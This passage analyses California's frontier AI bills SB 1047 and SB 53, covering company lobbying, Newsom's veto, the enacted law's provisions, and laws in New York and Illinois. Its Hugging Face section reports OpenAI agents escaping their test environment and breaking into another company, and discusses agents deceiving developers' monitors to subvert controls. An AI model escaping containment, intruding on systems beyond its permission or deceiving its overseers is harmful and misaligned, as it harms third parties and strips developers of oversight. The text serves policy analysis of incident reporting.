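Anthropic conceded part of the critics' case in its August letter. If the law required only transparency, it wrote, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Anthropic wanted liability to provide a stronger incentive. But liability does little to make a company guard against a disaster whose damages it could not pay or that it does not believe will happen. In those cases, Anthropic's July plan would have left public disapproval as the main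 pressure on the company until the danger was imminent.

In its August letter, Anthropic suggested other ways to put pressure on developers earlier, including regulation through insurance and private regulators with incentives to prevent catastrophes. An insurer, for example, could raise a careless developer's premiums before anything went wrong. Neither idea was in the July proposal, so the August letter answers the critics better.

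### Whether early rules would have locked in bad practice

Anthropic compared protocols to "wet clay" and warned that prescriptive rules could lock the industry into poor practices for a long time. Under its own policy, for example, Anthropic tested for dangerous autonomy in 2023 with five tasks that it called placeholders and later replaced. If a regulator had required every company to run those tasks, companies might have kept using them after better tests were available.

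Even the July version of SB 1047 did not prescribe tests. It let developers choose their own and amend their protocols. The risk of lock-in came mainly from how companies might have responded to the threat of penalties. Once a regulator had accepted one company's tests, other companies' lawyers might have advised copying them, because a new method could be harder to defend even if it was better. The August amendments made this less likely by removing the Frontier Model Division and limiting the penalties.

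The LessWrong critic questioned whether precise descriptions would cause lock-in. An industry might converge on the wrong test, but the critic did not see why publishing tests in enough detail for others to repeat would make that more likely. Outsiders who can repeat a test can also discover that it is a bad one. The argument seems right about detail, but it does not answer Anthropic's worry about the state deciding which tests are good enough.

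Some of the bill's supporters also opposed detailed rules. Mowshowitz defended "reasonable care" partly because he thought developers would like the alternatives even less, such as the government telling them exactly which tests to run.

In August 2024, Anthropic thought that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be settled in as little as two to three. The forecast about misuse has held up better. By September 2026, OpenAI had given a model its Critical rating for cybersecurity. But Anthropic states in its current policy that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

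This supports Anthropic's view that detailed rules written in 2024 would have become outdated. But it is also a problem for a plan that relied on companies to develop best practices through experiment, because the dangerous capabilities arrived before the practices did. One commenter on the critique had similarly argued that if very powerful AI was two to three years away, and an agency would take two to three years to set up, the state could not wait for the field to mature.

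### A company helping to write its own rules

Anthropic would have been subject to the law it was helping to amend. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, criticised the legislature for weakening the bill on Anthropic's recommendations, particularly by limiting the Attorney General's power to sue over negligence before a catastrophe. A commenter on the LessWrong critique thought it unrealistic to expect Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to decide on their own which safety measures were appropriate, and predicted that governments would eventually set the rules.

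Anthropic's requests for a longer deadline for reporting incidents, narrower whistleblower protections and freedom to choose the contents of its protocol would all have reduced its own legal risk. A duty to publish a protocol would also have burdened Anthropic less than most companies, because it already had one.

But some of Anthropic's proposals would have exposed it to more legal risk. It accepted that developers should share liability for catastrophes that other people caused with their models, whereas the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. Anthropic also asked for legal action against companies that misrepresented their safety plans. Its fine-tuning rule would have left the original developer responsible for more of what others did with its model. If a model cost $1 billion to train, another company would have had to spend more than $100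 million on fine-tuning to become the developer. Under the final text, the company would have had to spend more than $10 million and also meet the computing threshold.

Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its arguments, but it does not refute them. Its advice on the timing of test descriptions drew directly on relevant experience that the legislature lacked. But its advice on whistleblowers and the Attorney General's powers concerned how far the state should trust companies like Anthropic, and building AI models gives a company no special expertise on that question.

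## OpenAI, Google, Meta and the case against a state law

Anthropic wanted to change SB 1047, whereas OpenAI thought that states should not regulate frontier models. On 21 August 2024, the day Anthropic sent its letter to Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill.

### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of making sure companies develop and release frontier models safely. Kwon's main objection was that the bill dealt with national security. It relied on safety and security protocols to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it put state bodies in charge of enforcement. Kwon thought this work belonged to federal bodies such as the National Security Council, NIST and the intelligence agencies. He argued that if states competed with them for the few people who understood the risks, the country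 would spread its expertise too thinly.

He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the US lead in AI. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

The argument about expertise has some merit. SB 1047 left testing to developers and audits to private firms, but the Attorney General would have needed specialists to challenge a company's precautions against biological weapons in court, and much of the relevant information is secret.

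The warning that companies would leave California is weaker. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not have helped OpenAI. Withholding models was a more realistic threat. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the European Union because regulation there was unpredictable.

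Kwon offered existing federal efforts as the alternative. He wrote that OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the Biden administration had "reinforced our existing practices", and listed three bills in Congress that the company had endorsed. He said one would give congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would strengthen the AI workforce. None of those aims involves requiring companies to test their models or withhold dangerous ones. Apart from the reporting rules in Biden's executive order, the federal alternative consisted mainly of the companies' own promises.

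Kwon did not mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the most detailed of the company's promises, although it covered the same weapons that he wanted to leave to the federal government. Mentioning it would have helped Wiener argue that California should hold OpenAI to a plan it had already published.

### What OpenAI had already promised

Wiener replied the same day, saying that the bill asked large AI labs to "do what they've already committed to doing" and test their models for catastrophic risks. He added that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision". This was a slight exaggeration, because Kwon had objected to state enforcement, but he did not identify any duty that OpenAI would have struggled to meet.

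Wiener overstated OpenAI's support when he said that the company had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Kwon had supported only the intent behind some of those provisions.

The table compares the bill's main duties with what OpenAI had promised in its framework and to the White House.

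| Duty under SB 1047 | Had OpenAI promised it by August 2024? | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for catastrophic risks before release | Yes | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes, if its risk was above "medium" with safeguards | A legal standard that also covered smaller disasters |
| Protect model weights | Yes, with tighter security for riskier models | Protection against sophisticated attackers from the start of training |
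| Publish a safety plan | Yes, and it had done so | Required contents, a yearly review and a duty to follow the plan |
| Let outsiders check | Partly: audits of test results and safeguards, with no fixed schedule | A yearly audit of compliance, with a published report |
| Be able to shut down every copy it controlled | No | The whole duty |
| Send the state a signed statement of compliance every year | No | The whole duty |
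| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No | The whole duty |

Wiener was right about testing, the only duty he named. OpenAI had also promised some version of four other duties. The remaining three were new, as was the state's power to enforce any of the duties. Wiener's claim was less true of Meta and xAI, which had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks but had not yet done so.

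According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Wiener argued in legislative hearings that the bill was necessary even if developers were going to test their models anyway, because nobody knew who would be running the companies in five years or how much pressure they would face to make a profit.

Wiener had made a similar case in his letter to Lofgren of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended a more invasive approach to the US Senate in 2023, under which companies would need a government licence or clearance. Altman had been talking about a federal licence, so OpenAI was not necessarily being inconsistent in opposing a state law. But it is hard to argue that SB 1047 was too burdensome for OpenAI when its chief executive had proposed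 something stricter.

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta had more at stake than OpenAI because it published the weights of its Llama models. In June 2024, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman said there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required, and that companies and governments were still working out which to use.

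A month earlier, at the Seoul summit, Meta had promised to set thresholds for severe risks and keep its models below them. If nobody could measure those risks, Meta could not keep that promise either. But a company can reasonably use an unproven test to guide its own decisions and still object to a law that penalises it for choosing the wrong test.

SB 1047 partly met this objection by letting developers choose their own tests. The final bill's reasonable care standard would also have let a court consider how little anyone knew at the time. Wiener told Lofgren that NIST had published draft guidance in July, and that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never act.

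Sherman also argued, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would make AI less safe and "jeopardize open-source models" that start-ups rely on. Meta expected developers to stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for every use of them. The final text did not make developers responsible for every use, but it did require them to take reasonable care over copies they could no longer control.

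Meta did not propose a fix for this. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company agreed with Wiener's goals but called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta then declined to discuss the August amendments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year of the bill passing. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese anyway, though this might have happened sooner if SB 1047 had become law.

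Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google DeepMind had published its own safety framework only that May. Microsoft also sent a long letter, but one of its lobbyists told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

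### The trade associations

Much of the lobbying went through trade associations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill to the end, even though Anthropic had decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI and the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz also had their own lobbyists registered to work on the bill.

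The trade groups and Wiener drew opposite conclusions from the voluntary White House commitments. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition told legislators that many of its members had signed them because they wanted a national approach. Wiener cited them as evidence that the bill required little more.

On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), TechNet and twelve other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They objected mainly that it would make developers liable for other people's actions. They compared an AI developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and who is automatically liable if someone does.

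This misdescribes the bill, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The coalition also asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model without eliminating all possibility of a critical harm. It could, just as carmakers can reasonably sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people with them.

The coalition also gives a more convincing example, in which someone fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer deliberately left out. An engine maker would not usually have to test what other people might build with its engines, but SB 1047 required developers to consider this kind of modification before release. The case for treating AI differently from engines is strongest for cheap fine-tuning, whose dangers are easy to foresee.

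Some trade groups were open to state action. The Chamber's coalition offered to support a Californian executive order or bill the following year, perhaps one based on federal safety standards. In May, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) had published a coalition letter that proposed letting NIST finish its work before the state considered requiring safety protocols. When SIIA requested a veto on 30 August, it wrote that the science of measuring these risks was still in its infancy. If so, that was also a reason to doubt how much the companies' voluntary tests could show.

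### Support from a rival and from staff

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, announced his support for the bill on 26 August. He said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, since he had long wanted AI regulated like other risky technologies. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed a law that his rival opposed. But if xAI trained a covered model, the bill would have required it to write a safety protocol from scratch.

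Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered Kwon's letter within days. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed it. They also rejected the argument that California should wait for Congress, since a later federal law could override the state's. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position.

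Kokotajlo had already given The Markup an example of why he did not trust OpenAI to follow its own procedures. In 2022, he said, Microsoft released an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

The bill would probably not have covered that model, since even the leading models of mid-2024 were trained with far less computing power than its threshold. The incident is better evidence for Kokotajlo's broader point that a company in a hurry may ignore its own rules.

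Employees had already influenced the bill. That June, a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter arguing that special governance structures were not enough to overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. They also wanted better protection for whistleblowers who reported risks that no law yet covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of its analysis and recommended stronger protections. The final bill protected whistleblowers who warned of unreasonable risk.

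On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. They said companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, which contradicted Meta and the trade groups. Some of the signatories worked on AI safety, but they were a small, self-selected share of the companies' staff, so the letter does not show what most employees thought. A researcher at one leading company told The Nation that colleagues working on safety seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill.

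### OpenAI's proposals since the veto

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI proposed to Newsom that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed both. Its federal agreement, with the US AI Safety Institute, came about a week after Kwon's letter to Wiener.

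Accepting a signed federal agreement as evidence of compliance would have spared companies from proving similar things to several governments. But these agreements were voluntary, and companies could negotiate the terms. California would have relied on a company's signature without checking what the company had agreed to do or whether it had done it.

By 2026 OpenAI was proposing a federal law based on state laws. On 2 June it published a blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, Congress would adopt the requirements common to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Saunders and Kokotajlo had similarly argued in 2024 that California could act first and Congress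 could override it later.

OpenAI had also changed its view of voluntary commitments. In 2024 Kwon had offered them as part of the alternative to SB 1047, but in the blueprint OpenAI wrote that the world needed more than "voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions".

OpenAI now wants other states to copy the core of these laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists that core as a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. SB 1047 would have required versions of all three. It also included a shutdown requirement, a duty of reasonable care, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, none of which is on Lehane's list for the states.

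Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still thinks states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. SB 1047 largely kept the state out of such reviews, but the independent testing and state shutdown power that a California agency recommended in November 2026 fit OpenAI's position less well.

OpenAI's federal proposal includes more testing than SB 1047 did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would have to evaluate the most advanced models before release. But Khan points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

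Khan's main concern is that companies could lose their existing duties under state law before a working federal system exists to replace them. Congress could override state laws quickly, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests on which the federal system depends. Nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control, for instance, and OpenAI did not define "severe risk", the term that determines what companies must evaluate.

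Wiener told OpenAI that he doubted Congress would act. Almost two years later, in July 2026, the bipartisan proposal that Lehane praised was still a discussion draft.

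## SB 53: the law California enacted instead

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 keeps the part of SB 1047 that was closest to the companies' existing promises and drops most of the rest.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation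 to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and to keep pace with them.

Newsom wrote in the same message that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. None of his objections was an argument against requiring a protocol. The first two concerned which developers should have to write one, and if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to require protocols from more developers. His demand for adaptability is closer to an argument against protocols, since a plan written before training can go out of date. But the protocol was one of the more adaptable parts of SB 1047, because developers chose their own tests and had to review the document every year. The objection applies better to the bill's $100 million threshold, which state officials could adjust only for inflation.

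Newsom also rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He disagreed with the claim that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes it as unusual that eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened against the bill.

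Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The two criticisms are compatible if the bill picked the wrong models. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is more open to his main objection than the bill he vetoed. It still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature admitted that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that it might then need to pass another law. The choice of models therefore seems unlikely to have been the only reason for the veto.

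### The working group's advice

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state design "workable guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

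The group started from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which had evidence about the dangers of its products and kept it from the public. Its recommendations were mostly about getting information out of companies:

- developers should disclose more about their safety and security practices and their tests before release;
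- independent researchers should be able to evaluate models, with legal protection if they act in good faith;
- the law should protect whistleblowers;
- the government should collect reports of harmful incidents, as it does in other industries;
- legislators should match each threshold to its purpose and avoid relying on computing power alone.

The group did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and he added the requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports after the group had finished. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

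SB 53 follows the group's advice on disclosure more closely than its advice on verification. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not have to hire any.

### The two texts compared

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls SB 53 an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The table compares the enacted law with the enrolled text of SB 1047. Several of SB 53's figures changed during 2025. An earlier draft, for example, set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

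| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers covered | All developers of covered models | Most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Written plan | Safety and security protocol, before training | Frontier AI framework |
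| Contents | Nine items, including protections that amount to reasonable care | Ten subjects, with the developer's approach to each |
| Duty to follow the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or, for most categories, at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No |
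| Full shutdown | Capability required before training | No requirement |
| Third-party audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; damages | No new duty of care |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing, then 30 percent, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, whether or not it caused harm |

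According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators renamed the protocol a "frontier AI framework" late in the session and required it only of large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model only has to publish a basic report with each release, report serious incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue would count as a smaller company, however capable its model was.

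The ten subjects include how a developer sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already covered much of this. The law requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum standard for it, so it has no equivalent of SB 1047's item A. It also lacks an equivalent of item B, which required wording that an outsider could check.

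The duty to follow the framework is weaker without item B. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds it legally unclear what would count as a violation. This gives a company's lawyers a good reason to prefer vague promises, and SB 53 does little to stop them.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about honesty. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. SB 1047's clause on false statements applied only to those that already violated other state law.

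SB 1047 and SB 53 both cover a company's internal use of its own models. SB 1047 would have required a full risk assessment before such use began. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies could publish redacted versions of these confidential summaries with little extra burden.

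### A narrower definition of catastrophe

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is more precise than SB 1047's definition of critical harm. A court would not have to decide how many casualties count as "mass casualties", because the law gives a number. But the definition covers fewer kinds of disaster. The model has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
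- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose criminals use a model's precise instructions to attack an electricity network and cause $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 would have counted this as a critical harm. Under SB 53 it probably would not count, because humans directed the attack and the model stayed under its user's control. SB 53 also has no catch-all category, so it would not cover a drone attack that humans planned with a model's help. Because the harm has to come from a single incident, a model that stole $100 million on each of 20 occasions might never meet the threshold.

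SB 53's definition is broader in one respect. Both texts exclude harm from information that people can get elsewhere, but under SB 53 the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model on which most AI products run. SB 1047 would also have excluded harm from information available from smaller models.

### What happened to shutdown, audits and liability

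A 2025 draft of SB 53 contained a weaker version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. A developer that lacked this ability could have complied by saying so. The enacted law omits this provision, as well as the mandatory audits that had appeared in a draft.

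In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions, and attributes its weakening to technology industry lobbying.

SB 53's penalties are easier to impose than SB 1047's but much smaller. Under SB 1047, a developer that broke a promise without hurting anyone could have faced only an injunction, whereas SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer. Newsom had written in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors" must be clear and enforceable, and SB 53's consequences are fairly clear but hardly severe for the companies it covers.

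Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical companies, would both do better under SB 53 than under SB 1047. Alder broke its framework by cutting its tests short and could owe $1 million. Birch kept its weak promises and would owe the state nothing. Their victims could still sue both for ordinary negligence, but without a statutory duty of reasonable care to rely on.

### How close it came to Anthropic's plan

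SB 53 adopts nearly all of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal except liability after a catastrophe.

The legislature had refused six of Anthropic's requests outright in 2024. SB 53 grants roughly four of them. It allows 15 days to report an incident, does not require checks on cloud customers, and has no catch-all category of harm. It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which covers much of the national security exemption Anthropic wanted. A fifth request concerned the contents of the developer's plan, and SB 53 lists the subjects but leaves the substance to the developer.

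The sixth was to protect only whistleblowers who reported false statements or a failure to follow the protocol. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer outside those roles who noticed such a danger might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

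Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company would have preferred a federal law but thought AI would advance before politicians in Washington agreed on one. It also noted that the bill would require practices that Anthropic and several competitors already followed.

The lack of liability in SB 53 matters because Anthropic had relied on liability to make companies write good protocols. The state can fine a company for breaking its promises, but SB 53 puts no legal pressure on a company that promises very little to promise more. Anthropic's endorsement shows that it considered the law better than none, and the law also imposed on its rivals a duty that Anthropic was already meeting.

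### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and two have largely followed it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline SB 1047 would have set, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). New York amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds the text of the two laws "substantially identical" on frameworks and internal use.

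Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly audit, which California and New York left out of their laws. It also lets employees report concerns through the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline and stops cities from passing their own rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three states' definitions and enforcement nearly identical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

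Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws also let a developer meet some state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. In California this applies to incident reports. OpenAI had asked for more in August 2025, proposing that a signed agreement with a federal agency count as compliance.

### The Hugging Face incident under both definitions

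In 2026, OpenAI agents left the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both of Wiener's bills were meant to bring this kind of event to the state's attention, but Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

Under SB 53, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
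2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of the agents, as the third category describes, but that category also requires death or injury, and none was reported. The first category has the same requirement, and the second would require harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic.

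That leaves deception, the only category that does not depend on actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that such a clause can decide whether a company has to report anything before harm occurs. The law does not define "deceptive techniques". An agent that broke through a barrier without disguising its actions would have defeated its developer's controls, but arguably without deceiving anyone. If it had hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitors, the case for a report would be much stronger. The exception for evaluations might not have helped OpenAI in that case, because a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer. The state's conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of the law, but it depends on details of the agents' behaviour.

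SB 1047 used a different test. The enrolled text defined an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through any of the following:

- a model's autonomous behaviour, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

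The agents' escape fits the third item and probably the first, since presumably nobody had asked them to attack a real company. It is harder to say whether the escape increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a breach of a website for AI developers did not make a $500 million attack on critical infrastructure any more likely. The Attorney General could have answered that the incident showed that the agents could break into a real company and that OpenAI's controls could not contain them. The Attorney General's argument seems better, although "increases" is an awkward word for an event that mostly revealed an existing risk. OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had occurred.

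A report would mainly have helped by alerting the state early, so that it could ask whether other companies had the same problem. SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal use might eventually have given officials some of the same information, but only if OpenAI had included the risk in its assessments. A report would not have prevented the breach, and neither text required the developer to warn the victim.

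The gap was partly deliberate. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original definition resembled SB 1047's and included incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the state replaced it with SB 53's in 2026. Fewer reports mean less work for companies and officials, but near misses are often the most useful incidents to learn from, because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone.

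Wiener thinks choosing a narrower law was a mistake. After the incident, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, said in August 2026 that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) presents the request as a reversal.

### The first year in force

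*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a possible early test of the duty to follow a framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. Breaking such a commitment could violate SB 53, and it is much easier to check whether a document exists than whether a company's safeguards are sufficient.

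A private group raised the problem, roughly as critics had expected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These can reveal a missing publication, but they are less likely to reveal that a company published everything on time and skipped half its tests. The organisation also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

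Other assessments have been more favourable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, argues that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

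Several people behind the Carnegie report have a stake in the approach or have moved to organizations it affects. Cuéllar, one of the writers, had helped lead the working group that first proposed "trust but verify", and he now works at Anthropic. One of the advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. All three finished working on the report before they moved. Their experience probably made it better informed, but it is not an outside assessment of the law.

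According to the Carnegie report, state officials also still have to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how to decide which incident reports need attention first. If the state insisted on detailed frameworks, it could recover some of what SB 1047's item B would have required.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how much evidence SB 53 is producing. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and the summaries on internal use from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents starting in 2027.

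By November 2026 the Newsom administration no longer wanted developers to decide what their frameworks contained. According to the governor's announcement, the Government Operations Agency recommended that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for every AI company. Companies could presumably still exceed the baseline, but a company like Birch could no longer comply by keeping inadequate promises. The agency also recommended wider incident reporting, which could close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Another recommendation was a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

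In the same announcement, Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The criticism applies in part to SB 53, under which companies write their own rules and the state can only enforce them. It applies less to SB 1047, which he vetoed and which would have held those rules to a standard of reasonable care.

The recommendation goes further than SB 1047, which let developers choose their own tests and thresholds. It also revives Anthropic's earlier concern that a state agency would choose the wrong precautions and lock them in. That concern is now easier to answer for some precautions than for others. The incidents of 2026 would clearly support a rule requiring companies to contain agents during testing, but it would be much harder to write a rule specifying which test proves that a model cannot help build a biological weapon.

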